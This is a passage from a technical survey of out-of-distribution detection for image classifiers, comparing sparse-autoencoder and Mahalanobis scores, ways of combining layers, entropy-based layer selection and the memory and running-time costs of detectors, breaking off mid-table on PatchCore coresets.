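Much of the gain comes from three datasets that look nothing like ImageNet: handwritten digits, greyscale clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients. On the other five, the standard OpenOOD sets for ImageNet, the autoencoder averages 88.9% with the ViT, against 87.5% for relative Mahalanobis distance, and 84.0% with the ResNet-50, against 84.3% for the largest logit. In Shin and Kim's experiments on the same five datasets, Mahalanobis++ averages 87.9% with the ViT and 87.0% with the ResNet-50. Karmacharya and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis++, and the two sets of experiments may differ in details, but the comparison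 gives no reason to prefer the autoencoder on a ResNet-50.

The features can also be used to describe an input that triggers a warning. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a short label for each feature, such as "spiders on a spider web", based on the 25 training images that activated the feature most. They then asked GPT-5.5 whether the labels of an image's most active features fitted the image. The labels fitted known images more often than OOD images, and the gap was larger in later layers.

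A user could therefore see, for example, that a photograph of psoriasis activated a feature labelled "dark round spot" and judge that the network had misread it. But the labels do not affect the novelty score, and a mismatch does not prove that the feature caused the warning. Karmacharya and colleagues caution that a mismatch in a late layer may result from changes in an earlier one. The same model wrote and judged the labels, with instructions to reject only those that clearly did not fit. More generally, Shin and Kim point out that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn substantially different features, so two monitors for the same classifier could explain the same warning differently.

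Adding intermediate layers to the final one improved the autoencoder method on every dataset. It also improved nearest neighbours, with both raw activations and autoencoder features, but sometimes made relative Mahalanobis distance worse. The classes overlap at early layers, so their distributions are almost the same as the overall distribution. Subtracting the distance to the overall distribution from the distance to a class, as the relative method does, may therefore leave mostly noise. Karmacharya and colleagues did not test this explanation.

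### Directions chosen for the predicted class

Shin and Kim also train a sparse autoencoder, but use it only to choose directions. For each class, they take the 16 features that are most active on average and find the subspace their directions span. In that subspace, they estimate a mean and a 16 × 16 covariance matrix from at most 300 training images of the class. The matrix has only 136 distinct entries, so this avoids the shortage of images. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class, measured in that class's subspace.

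They designed this score as an addition to an existing detector. After putting both scores on the same scale using known validation images, the monitor adds half of the new score to the old one. This raised near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors they tried on all seven networks. When they added different scores to Mahalanobis++, the near-OOD AUROCs showed how much the choice of directions matters:

| Score added to Mahalanobis++ | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
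|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.9 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| 16 random directions | 79.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| 16 random autoencoder features | 79.3 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| all dimensions, class covariance with shrinkage | 80.5 | 75.6 | 79.1 |
| 16 most active autoencoder features of the class | 81.2 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| leading principal components of the class | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.4 |

The rows with random directions show that keeping few dimensions is not enough, because the directions also have to suit the predicted class. Class-specific PCA does better than the autoencoder on two of the three networks, so a builder can get most of the benefit without training an autoencoder. The autoencoder was more consistent over all seven networks, at most 0.9 points behind the best choice of subspace, compared with 1.9 for PCA.

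These results favour directions in which the class varies or responds strongly, whereas the experiments on house numbers and factory defects favoured directions in which known data hardly vary. The kind of novelty may explain the difference. Psoriasis might activate the features typical of melanoma, but in unusual proportions, which a score within melanoma's subspace can detect. Texture images, which contain no objects, deviate little within the subspace of the predicted class. On the two transformers, the class-specific score alone had an AUROC of only about 74% to 78% for them. Adding it to Mahalanobis++ on the ViT-B/16 lowered far-OOD AUROC from 93.3% to 92.3%.

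## Combining several layers

Different kinds of novelty stand out at different depths, so a monitor that uses several layers may catch inputs that it would miss using any single layer. The monitor can merge the layers' feature vectors before scoring them, merge the layers' scores, or make a separate decision for each layer and merge the decisions. Each added layer's features also vary among ordinary inputs, which can hide a signal from another layer or cause extra false alarms.

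### Joining or mixing feature vectors

Concatenation puts the vectors of several layers end to end and scores them as one long vector. With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor then takes into account how the layers normally vary together. Suppose that two layers output one feature each, both with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.9. An input with the values 1 and −1 is unremarkable at either layer, and its two squared distances add up to only 2. The squared distance of the joined vector is

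$$\frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{1 + 1.8 + 1}{0.19} = 20,$$

because the two features almost always move in the same direction in training. An input with the values 1 and 1 scores about 1.05. If the layers varied independently, the joined distance would equal the sum of the separate ones, and concatenation would gain nothing.

The drawback of joining layers is the number of dimensions. Joining the 12 layers of a ViT-B/16 gives 9,216 dimensions, so inverting the covariance matrix without shrinkage requires more than 9,216 training images. In the comparison by Walkowiak and colleagues, joining layers sometimes improved detection considerably and sometimes made it worse.

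Mixing layers avoids this growth. In *X-Mahalanobis*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate an importance weight for each layer of a pretrained transformer, use these weights to mix the layers' representations, and measure the Mahalanobis distance in the mixed space. They report better detection than earlier methods with and without fine-tuning, including when some classes have far fewer training images than others.

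A weighted sum of transformer layers still has 768 numbers, but it can cancel a signal. If a novel input raises a feature by 1 at one layer and lowers it by 1 at another, an equal mix of the two does not change. Equal weights also favour early layers more than they appear to. Each layer's vector already contains the updates of all the layers before it, so the average over $L$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{L-k+1}{L}\,u_k.$$

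In a 12-layer model, the first layer's update keeps its full weight and the last layer's update gets one twelfth.

### Adding scores

Layers of different sizes produce scores on different scales. If the features follow a normal distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance of known images has a standard deviation of about 11 at a layer with 64 features and 32 at a layer with 512. An input that scores two standard deviations too high adds 23 to the total at the small layer and 64 at the large one, although it is equally unusual at both. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore standardise each layer's score before adding:

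$$S(x) = \sum_{l} \frac{S_l(x) - m_l}{s_l}$$

Here $m_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of layer $l$'s scores on the training images. It would be safer to compute them on known images that the network did not train on.

Averaging scores across layers can help by cancelling noise, but it cannot move the average known score and the average novel score further apart than they are at the best single layer. *Mysteries of the Deep* claims otherwise, but the gap after averaging is the average of the layers' gaps, so two layers with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 give a gap of 0.2. Averaging can beat the best layer only if it shrinks the scores' random variation by a larger factor than it shrinks the gap, which requires layers whose errors are at least partly independent.

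### Votes and alarms

The monitor can also give each layer its own threshold. Under a majority vote, it rejects an input when more than half of the layers reject it. Under the most cautious rule, it warns if any layer warns.

That rule raises the false-alarm rate. If four independent monitors each reject 5% of known inputs, the probability that all four accept a known input is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the combined false-alarm rate is 18.5%. A clinic that takes 1,000 photographs would get about 185 false alarms, compared with 50 from a single monitor. With 12 monitors, the rate would be 46%.

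Real layers are not independent, because they process the same image one after another. If each of the four monitors rejects 5% of known inputs, the combined rate can range from 5%, when they all reject the same inputs, to 20%, when no two reject the same one. Limiting each monitor to 1.25% keeps the combined rate at or below 5% in every case, but each monitor then misses more novel inputs.

A majority vote instead lowers the false alarm rate. Three independent monitors with 5% false alarms each would together reject only 0.7% of known inputs, so each layer can use a stricter threshold.

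A fair comparison has to give every rule the same total false-alarm rate. The table does this for four independent layers with normally distributed scores, each rule rejecting 5% of known inputs. It shows the share of novel inputs caught when novelty raises the score by three standard deviations at one layer only, and when it raises the score by one standard deviation at every layer:

| Rule | Large shift at one layer | Small shift at every layer |
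|---|---|---|
| best single layer | 91% | 26% |
| sum of the scores | 44% | 64% |
| at least three layers warn | 15% | 52% |
| any layer warns | 79% | 37% |

The sum suits a weak signal spread over many layers, and the any-layer rule suits a strong signal at an unpredictable depth. The 91% in the first column assumes that the builder picked the right layer, since any of the other three would catch only 5%. Correlation between layers reduces the sum's advantage on spread-out signals. If the layers were perfectly correlated, the sum would catch 26%, the same as one layer.

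In the box monitors of Henzinger and colleagues, the any-layer rule is equivalent to concatenation if each layer has one box per class, because an input falls outside the box at some layer exactly when it falls outside a single box around the joined vector. A monitor on three layers therefore rejects every input, known or novel, that a monitor on one or two of them would reject. It still accepts every training image used to build the boxes, so the extra false alarms occur only on new images, and testing on the training set will not reveal them.

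### Weights fitted to OOD examples

Equal weights treat a useless layer like a useful one. Lee and colleagues, who introduced the Mahalanobis detector, gave each layer its own weight $\alpha_l$:

$$S(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l\, S_l(x)$$

As Anthony and Kamnitsas describe the method, logistic regression finds the weighted sum of layer scores that best separates known images from OOD images collected in advance. This is a problem because the monitor is meant to catch inputs nobody has collected. A layer that would detect an unforeseen shift contributes only noise on the collected examples, so those examples provide no basis for giving it any weight.

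Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this with their artificial defects on chest X-rays. They fitted one set of weights to grey squares and another to white rings. Each set worked for its own defect but made detection of the other worse. No single set was best for both. They concluded that searching for an ideal weighting may be ill-advised when the possible shifts can't be predicted.

Their alternative divides the network into branches wherever it reduces the size of its feature maps, which gives four branches in both a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. Within a branch, the monitor adds the standardised scores of all modules, or only those that follow a ReLU. The branches stay separate, each with its own score. These are AUROCs for the X-rays with pacemakers and for patients of a sex absent from training:

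| Combination | ResNet-18, pacemakers | ResNet-18, unseen sex | VGG-16, pacemakers | VGG-16, unseen sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum over the network, equal weights | 64.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4 | 70.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| best branch, ReLU outputs only | 76.2 | 71.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| best single module | 75.1 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

On the ResNet-18, removing one poor layer from the sum gained six to seven points. The equal-weight sum uses raw distances, so the last hidden layer may have dominated it simply because its distances are larger. Branches are attractive because the best one does about as well as the best single module, and there are only four branches to choose from instead of dozens of modules. But both rows depend on an oracle that selects the best option using the OOD images. For pacemakers on the ResNet-18, the other three branches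 score between 63.6% and 71.7%.

Anthony and Kamnitsas gave each branch its own threshold and flagged an image if any branch exceeded its threshold, so they didn't have to choose a single branch. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of known images accepted and the share of novel images caught. When the test included both shifts, the four thresholds reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a sum with optimised weights and 67.6% for an equal-weight sum that left out the last hidden layer.

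A grid search had set those four thresholds using the same two shifts, and Anthony and Kamnitsas present the result as an upper bound. The experiment shows that one set of thresholds can work for two different shifts, but it gives no method for finding such thresholds when the shifts are unknown, so the objection to Lee and colleagues' weights also applies here.

### When more layers do not help

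Guglielmo and Masana tried to avoid choosing layers. They computed the energy at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and put the values in a vector. Three detectors compared this vector with those of the training images. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and another used the average distance to the nearest neighbours. The third was a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses a vector and reconstructs it, and it treated a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty.

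| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| energy of the logits alone | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| all energies, nearest neighbours | 85.09 | 88.98 |
| all energies, autoencoder | 81.77 | 86.24 |
| all energies, Mahalanobis distance | 66.53 | 87.59 |
| best hidden layer, chosen by an oracle | 90.25 | 96.00 |

All three AUROCs are lower than the logits' AUROC, even though at least one hidden layer in the same network beats the logits on every OOD dataset. OpenOOD's version of Lee and colleagues' multi-layer Mahalanobis detector did even worse, averaging 60.4% for near OOD and 73.9% for far OOD.

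Some results were better than the averages suggest. The Mahalanobis version beat the logits on handwritten digits (99.1% against 94.3%), house numbers (94.3% against 91.8%) and textures (93.3% against 89.5%), but it dropped to 63.7% on scene photographs, where the logits reached 89.3%. The energies therefore contain information about these shifts, but the detectors had no way to identify which layers were reliable for a given input. A further weakness of the nearest-neighbour version is that it does not rescale the energies, so it depends most on the layers where they vary most.

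Olber and colleagues combined on/off patterns from several layers. They ranked the layers by how accurately each one detected a set of OOD validation images, kept the best $k$, and tested the result on other OOD datasets. One version adds up how far each layer's scaled Hamming distance lies above that layer's threshold. The other takes a majority vote, so $k$ has to be odd. These are their average accuracies in per cent:

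| Layers | VGG-16, sum | VGG-16, vote | ResNet-50, sum | ResNet-50, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.39 | 79.57 | 79.05 | 77.75 |
| 5 | 81.94 | 80.92 | 79.03 | 77.46 |
| 7 | 82.01 | 82.35 | 79.15 | 77.11 |
| 9 | 82.23 | 83.26 | 79.15 | 77.50 |

Voting with nine layers instead of three raised accuracy by 3.7 points on the VGG-16 but made no real difference on the ResNet-50. One possible reason is that a ResNet's residual connections carry the same activations from layer to layer, so its layers tend to be wrong on the same inputs and adding more votes helps little. Olber and colleagues did not test this explanation. When they instead chose each layer's pooling by a criterion that favours low distance thresholds, the accuracy of the ResNet-50's vote fell from 79.5% with three layers to 76.4% with nine.

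### Neuron activation coverage

Extra layers helped much more in a method that scores every neuron separately. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from software testing, where untested code is more likely to contain undiscovered faults. The method counts a neuron's value as a sign of out-of-distribution input if training data rarely or never produced that value.

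The method works in four steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's output by a gradient that measures how strongly the neuron influences the prediction's departure from a uniform distribution over the classes. A sigmoid function squeezes the product into the range from 0 to 1, which gives the neuron's state $\hat z_i$.
2. From a sample of training images, build a histogram for each neuron that estimates the density $\kappa_i$ of its states.
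3. Give a new image's state the coverage $\min(\kappa_i(\hat z_i), r)/r$, where $r$ is the density that counts as fully covered.
4. Average the coverage over the neurons of each layer and add the layers together. A low total suggests a novel input.

With $r = 1$, for example, three neurons whose states have training densities of 0, 0.5 and 3 get coverages of 0, 0.5 and 1, so their layer scores 0.5. The cap prevents a very common state in one neuron from hiding a state in another that never occurred in training.

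Liu and colleagues started with the last of a ResNet's four blocks and added earlier ones. The figures are FPR95, averaged over far-OOD datasets:

| Blocks used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.50 | 85.84 | 26.89 |
| 3 and 4 | 21.32 | 44.92 | 23.51 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 18.50 | 39.96 | 22.69 |
| all | 18.31 | 40.14 | 22.49 |

On CIFAR-100, the last block alone was only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 58.4%, and adding the third block nearly halved FPR95. Nearly all of the improvement came from adding the third and second blocks, and the first block made little difference on any dataset, although Liu and colleagues conclude that performance rises with the number of layers.

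The combination still misses some kinds of out-of-distribution images. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 73.6% of scene photographs from Places365, compared with 60.7% for nearest neighbours on the same network. It also needs careful tuning. Liu and colleagues chose the settings on OpenOOD's validation set. With the last block on CIFAR-10, making the sigmoid ten times steeper than they chose raised FPR95 from 23.5% to 92.7%.

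### Combining layers class by class

When a score measures the distance to each class, the monitor can combine layers in two ways. It can find the nearest class at every layer and then combine those distances, or it can combine the distances to each class over all layers and then find the nearest class. Darrin and colleagues use the second method for text classifiers.

Suppose an input has these distances:

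| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| early layer | 1 | 9 |
| late layer | 9 | 1 |

Taking the distance to the nearest class at each layer and then averaging gives 1, so the input looks familiar. Averaging each class's distances over the layers first gives 5 for both classes, so the input looks novel. With the second method, an input looks familiar only if it resembles the same class throughout the network, as known inputs usually do.

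Darrin and colleagues combine the layers without any OOD examples. Their simplest methods take the average or the minimum of the scores over the layers. Others use general-purpose anomaly detection to compare a text's scores at all layers with those of the training texts, much as Guglielmo and Masana do with energies. Darrin and colleagues report results close to those of an oracle that knows the best layer for each pair of datasets. This is a better outcome than Guglielmo and Masana's, perhaps because the scores are different. A larger distance from the training data indicates novelty at every layer, whereas novelty can raise the energy at one layer and lower it at another.

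### Selecting layers by entropy

Using all layers includes the useless ones, and choosing among them seems to require OOD examples. *Mysteries of the Deep* proposes a criterion that needs only unlabelled known images. It applies to CLIP models and uses maximum concept matching (MCM), the softmax score computed from image and text similarities:

1. Compute the MCM score of every known image at every layer, using the final layer's projection throughout.
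2. List the candidate combinations. Each includes the final layer and has at most five layers in all, which gives 562 candidates for a model with 12 layers.
3. For each candidate, average the scores of its layers, so that every known image gets one number.
4. Sort these numbers into a histogram with $B$ bins, and let $p_b$ be the share of images in bin $b$.
5. Calculate the entropy $H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$, which is 0 if all images fall into one bin and largest if they spread evenly over the bins.
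6. Keep the candidate with the lowest entropy and use it for all future inputs.

With ImageNet as the known data, the selected layers changed FPR95 as follows:

| OOD dataset | ViT-B/16, final layer | ViT-B/16, selected layers | ViT-B/32, final layer | ViT-B/32, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67 | 15.98 | 33.85 | 12.02 |
| SUN | 37.41 | 45.58 | 40.99 | 28.98 |
| Places | 43.67 | 35.71 | 46.71 | 35.69 |
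| Textures | 57.34 | 25.51 | 60.90 | 39.36 |
| average | 42.27 | 30.70 | 45.61 | 29.01 |

The average gains are large, but the monitor built on ViT-B/16 got worse on SUN, a collection of scene photographs. The same layers improved detection on Places, which also shows scenes, so scenes in general are not the problem. The selection procedure uses no information about either dataset, so a builder could not have predicted this loss. On near-OOD data, the selected layers raised the average AUROC from 68.1% to 75.7%.

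Selection helped other models less. It lowered FPR95 from 37.16% to 37.09% on the larger ViT-L/14, and from 45.2% to 41.6% on a ResNet version of CLIP. When the known images came from Pascal VOC, a smaller set of object photographs, selection lowered average FPR95 from 40.2% to 27.0% for the ViT-B/16, but only from 44.8% to 43.8% for the ViT-B/32. The ViT-B/32 also became worse at detecting scenes from Places, with FPR95 rising from 37.7% to 49.2%.

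Across the vision models in the comparison, combining three to six layers tended to give the largest gains. Detection performance changed little for supervised transformers however many layers were combined, and it got worse for the ViT-L/14 when many layers were combined.

In a test on the ViT-B/16, layers picked at random did about as well on average as layers picked by the entropy criterion, although their results varied more from one draw to the next. Most of the average gain may therefore come from adding some intermediate layers to the final one. The criterion would then be useful mainly for avoiding an unlucky draw, which still matters to a builder who can deploy only one combination.

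The best combinations also depend on the known data. Only four of the 50 best combinations for ImageNet were among the 50 best for Pascal VOC. Using one of those four for both datasets gave an average FPR95 of 30.0%, slightly worse than the 28.8% obtained when the entropy criterion chose separately for each dataset. However, finding a good shared combination required OOD images, which the entropy criterion did not need.

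### Why low entropy need not mean separation

*Mysteries of the Deep* treats low entropy as a sign that known scores are confident and concentrated, and therefore easy to separate from novel ones. This makes some sense, because if known images all score nearly the same, the threshold can be set close to that score, and novel images are unlikely to pass unless they score about the same. In tests on both ViT-B models, combinations with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95.

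But separation depends on where the novel scores fall, and the entropy of known scores contains no information about that. A simple case shows how the criterion can choose the wrong layers. Suppose there are two candidate combinations, and that high scores mean "known":

- With combination A, a quarter of the known images score 0.5, a quarter 0.6, a quarter 0.7 and a quarter 0.8. Every novel image scores 0.3.
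- With combination B, 90% of known images score 0.6 and 10% score 0.9. Novel images have exactly the same distribution.

If the bins are narrow enough to keep these values apart, A has an entropy of $\log 4 = 1.39$ and B has one of 0.33. The criterion selects B, whose AUROC is 50%, over A, whose AUROC is 100%. Early layers could plausibly behave like B, because a layer whose features do not yet match the text prompts may give almost the same score to every image, including novel ones.

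The choice can be even worse than this. If every novel image scored 0.9 under combination B, the entropy would still be 0.33, but the AUROC would be 5%.

### Averaging over several histograms

Entropy also depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose half of the known images score 0.24 and half score 0.26. Four equal bins between 0 and 1 have an edge at 0.25, so these nearly identical scores fall into two bins and have an entropy of 0.69. Scores of 0.1 for 80% of the images and 0.4 for the rest are much further apart, but their entropy is only 0.50. Three equal bins would reverse the order, because the first set's entropy would fall to 0 and the second's would stay at 0.50.

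*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (September 2026) examines this problem in medical data. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 known images, changing the number of bins lowered the AUROC by as much as 19.3 points. For each combination of up to four layers, the proposed method averages the entropy calculated with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. It then selects the combination with the lowest average.

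Some artefacts remain after averaging. If the bins are equally wide and cover the same range, all five histograms share the edges of the coarsest one, so the two groups at 0.24 and 0.26 would still look far apart. The finest histograms also influence the average most, because entropy can reach 4.16 with 64 bins but only 1.39 with four.

In practice, the averaged version was nonetheless much steadier. These are AUROCs for two medical versions of CLIP, with 16 bins for the single histogram:

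| Model and OOD data | Final layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, near | 50.5 | 29.1 | 54.6 |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, far | 84.3 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, near | 55.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, far | 8.6 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, near | 52.7 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, far | 46.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, near | 90.4 | 50.0 | 97.3 |
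| BioMedCLIP, brain, far | 49.0 | 60.7 | 100.0 |

Using five histograms instead of one gave better results in six of the eight rows and slightly worse results in one. Some of the gains over the final layer are less impressive than they look, because MCM with four similar prompts ranks foreign images above known brain scans at that layer. The near-OOD test for brain images also compares CT scans with MRI scans, a difference that many layers should be able to detect.

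The near-OOD tissue images are a real example of low entropy without separation. With one histogram, the criterion chose layers that scored 29.1% and 32.1%, well below both chance and the final layer, so images from other cancer types, species and scanners usually scored as more familiar than the known ones. Averaging over five histograms solved this for UniMedCLIP, though it reached only 54.6%, but not for BioMedCLIP. A better entropy estimate cannot help when the layers with the most concentrated scores for known images do not separate them from OOD images.

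The BioMedCLIP layers that scored 36.4% on near-OOD tissue reached 99.5% on far-OOD tissue, so a quick test with obviously foreign images would not have revealed the problem either. A builder who expects near-OOD inputs needs at least a few realistic examples of them to check the selected layers.

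## Memory and running time

The skin monitor needs little memory under almost any rule. Storing a 512-feature vector for each of its 1,500 training photographs takes 3 MB. Memory and speed start to limit the choice of rule when the training set has a million images, when the monitor stores features for every image position, or when it has to run on a small device.

### One budget for ImageNet

ImageNet-1K has $N$ = 1,281,167 training images and $C$ = 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50 gives $d$ = 2,048 pooled features per image. With 4 bytes per number, the references take up the following space:

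| Stored reference | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| all training vectors | $Nd$ | 10.5 GB |
| all on/off patterns | $Nd$ single bits | 328 MB |
| class means, one shared covariance matrix | $Cd + d^2$ | 25 MB |
| class means, one covariance matrix per class | $Cd + Cd^2$ | 16.8 GB |
| one box per class | $2Cd$ | 16.4 MB |
| one octagon per class | $2Cd^2$ | 33.6 GB |

For comparison, the ResNet-50's weights take up about 100 MB. A shared covariance matrix or a set of boxes adds little to that, while the full bank of vectors is a hundred times larger than the network.

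Only the vectors and the patterns take more memory as the number of training images grows. Doubling the number of classes doubles the memory for the boxes, the octagons and the separate covariance matrices, but adds only 8 MB to the version with a shared matrix. Doubling the number of features doubles the memory for the bank and the boxes, and roughly quadruples it for anything that stores a value for every pair of features. Clustering multiplies the memory for the boxes by the number of clusters per class.

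Adding layers takes little extra memory for covariance matrices if the monitor scores each layer separately. The four blocks of a ResNet-50 output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, or 3,840 in all. Four separate covariance matrices need 22 MB, and one matrix for the joined vector needs 59 MB. The bank of vectors grows to 19.7 GB either way.

Keeping positions separate takes far more memory. If the monitor stored all 49 positions of the last block instead of their average, the bank would grow from 10.5 GB to 514 GB. PaDiM, the factory detector with a separate normal distribution at each position, also needs a lot of memory because it stores a covariance matrix for each one. With 56 × 56 positions, it needs about 2.5 GB per product if it keeps all 448 features, compared with 125 MB if it keeps 100.

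Building a reference can take more memory than storing it. Boxes and covariance matrices take little memory to build because a program can process one image at a time, update the minima and maxima or the running sums, and then discard its vector. Henzinger and colleagues point out this advantage of boxes, though their program collects all vectors of a class before clustering them. They suggest an online clustering method for larger datasets.

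### Why a small reference can be slow

The number of operations per image depends on how the program arranges the calculation. For the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix, a direct program evaluates the formula once for each of the 1,000 classes, which takes about 4.2 billion multiplications. If the program factors the inverse covariance matrix as $\Sigma^{-1} = LL^\top$, the distance becomes

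$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) = \lVert L^\top z - L^\top\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

The builder can compute $L^\top\mu_c$ for every class in advance. The monitor then transforms each new vector once and computes 1,000 Euclidean distances, which takes 6.2 million multiplications in total and gives the same scores. This shortcut does not work with a separate matrix per class, because each new vector then needs a different transformation for every class.

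An exact search through all training vectors takes 2.6 billion multiplications. Comparing on/off patterns takes 41 million operations on 64-bit words, since each operation handles 64 features. A box monitor needs at most 4,096 comparisons per box and checks only the boxes of the predicted class.

Published timings do not follow these counts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports times for several detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Maximum softmax probability took 7.04 ms per image, essentially the time needed to run the network. Nearest neighbours with the full bank took 10.31 ms, and the Mahalanobis distance took 35.83 ms, although it stores about 400 times less reference data. The paper does not break these times down, but a program that evaluated the Mahalanobis formula one class at a time would lose most of the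 method's advantage.

The search added 3.3 ms. Reading 10.5 GB in that time would require a memory bandwidth of about 3,200 GB per second, more than a single graphics card of the time offered, so the program presumably searched for several images in one pass. A device that handles one photograph at a time and reads 50 GB per second would need about 0.2 seconds for the same search, if it had enough memory to hold the bank.

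### What Olber's Mahalanobis figure includes

Olber and colleagues timed many detectors on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. These are milliseconds per image:

| Detector | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| maximum softmax probability | 2 | 7 |
| energy | 3 | 8 |
| on/off patterns | 8 | 15 |
| ODIN | 10 | 28 |
| Mahalanobis | 217 | 86 |

Using the on/off patterns adds 6 to 8 ms to a plain forward pass. The search runs on the graphics card, and Olber and colleagues suggest search trees or hashing for larger training sets.

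The Mahalanobis figure covers more than computing one distance at one layer. Olber and colleagues do not break it down, but they used the settings from each method's official implementation. According to *EARLIN* (Nimi, Arefeen and colleagues, 2021), the original Mahalanobis detector and ODIN both first alter the input image slightly, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network.

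That preprocessing alone cannot explain the 217 ms, because ODIN also does it and takes only 10 ms on the same network. The original detector combines several layers, and the running time would multiply if the program repeated the preprocessing for each of them. The Mahalanobis detector is slower on the VGG-16 than on the ResNet-50, although the VGG-16 itself is faster, so most of the time must go into something other than a single forward pass. A builder who uses one layer and skips the preprocessing would need to measure the time again.

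### Decision diagrams, boxes and octagons

Cheng and colleagues store on/off patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and branches on the result. The monitor looks up a pattern by following a single path, which takes at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. Accepting all patterns within a larger Hamming distance of the stored ones does not lengthen the path.

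The size of the graph depends on how well the patterns share branches, and it can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 bits. In the traffic-sign network, they monitored the 21 neurons with the most influence on the score of the class. In the last hidden layer, a neuron's influence is the weight that connects it to the class.

Henzinger and colleagues ran into a much lower limit. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the diagram worked for a layer of 40 neurons, but building it for a layer of 84 exhausted the memory. Stored as a plain list, 84 bits for each of the 39,209 traffic-sign training images would take up only about 0.4 MB. The list that Olber and colleagues use therefore avoids the memory problem, but searching it takes longer with every added training image.

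On handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues compared the diagram at one layer with boxes at four layers:

| Monitor | Building | Checking 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| decision diagram, one layer | 48 s | 17 s |
| boxes, four layers | 8 s | 2 s |

The 8 seconds do not include clustering, which took another 159 seconds, so building the boxes was slower overall, although this is done only once. At run time, the boxes took about 0.2 ms per image, and no more than 0.8 ms on any of the four datasets.

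Octagons at a single layer took 121 seconds in the same setting, compared with 2 seconds for boxes at four layers. The difference grows with layer width. At 40 neurons, an octagon has 3,200 limits and a box has 80. At 2,048 features, an octagon has 8.4 million limits, so storing even one class takes 34 MB.

### Storing fewer vectors

The simplest way to shrink a bank is to keep a random sample. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet vectors, about 13 per class, which reduces the bank to 105 MB. The search then added no measurable time to the forward pass. Detection hardly changed:

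| Network training | Share kept | Average FPR95 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary classification loss | 100% | 54.68 | 10.31 ms |
| ordinary classification loss | 1% | 54.32 | 7.04 ms |
| contrastive loss | 100% | 38.47 | 10.47 ms |
| contrastive loss | 1% | 39.18 | 7.04 ms |

The largest loss on any single OOD dataset was 1.4 points, for pictures of textures with the contrastive network.

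The sample works this well only if $k$ shrinks with it. Sun and colleagues used the distance to the 1,000th neighbour in the full bank and to the 10th in the sample. In both cases, the sphere that reaches this neighbour contains about 0.08% of the bank, so its radius measures the same thing. In a space where the data vary in $m$ directions, the radius is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{k}{n\,p(z)}\right)^{1/m},$$

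where $n$ is the number of stored vectors and $p(z)$ is the density of known inputs around $z$. With $k = 10$, the number of sampled vectors in a given sphere typically varies by about a third, which looks like a serious error. But if $m = 20$, an error of a third in this count changes the radius by only about 1.4%, while a region with a tenth of the density has a radius 12% larger.

A percentage from ImageNet does not carry over to a small dataset. One per cent of the skin photographs is 15 vectors, five per class, and a rare type of mole would probably be missing from them. Dense prediction, where the monitor scores every part of a street scene, also seems to need more vectors. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) tested random samples of 1,000 to 1 million reference vectors for this task and found that performance was still improving at 1 million, but at that size the search took too much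 computation to be attractive.

### Coresets

A random sample mostly contains common cases. Suppose a memory bank holds 100 patch vectors from flawless products, 98 of them near 0 and two near 10, because a few products have a differently coloured screw. A random sample of five has a 90% chance of missing both rare vectors, in which case the monitor will raise a false alarm whenever that screw appears.

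PatchCore, the factory detector that compares patches regardless of position, selects its vectors differently. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, look for a subset $\mathcal{M}_C$ of the bank $\mathcal{M}$, called a coreset, that leaves no stored vector far from its nearest representative:

$$\mathcal{M}_C^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M}_C\subset\mathcal{M}}\ \max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ \min_{n\in\mathcal{M}_C}\lVert m-n\rVert_2$$

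Finding the best subset is computationally intractable for large banks, so the program approximates it by repeatedly adding the vector furthest from everything selected so far. In the example, if the first vector selected is near 0, the second is near 10. To save time, the program measures these distances after randomly projecting the vectors to fewer dimensions.

The results on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial product, are:

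| Bank | AUROC for whole images | AUROC for pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
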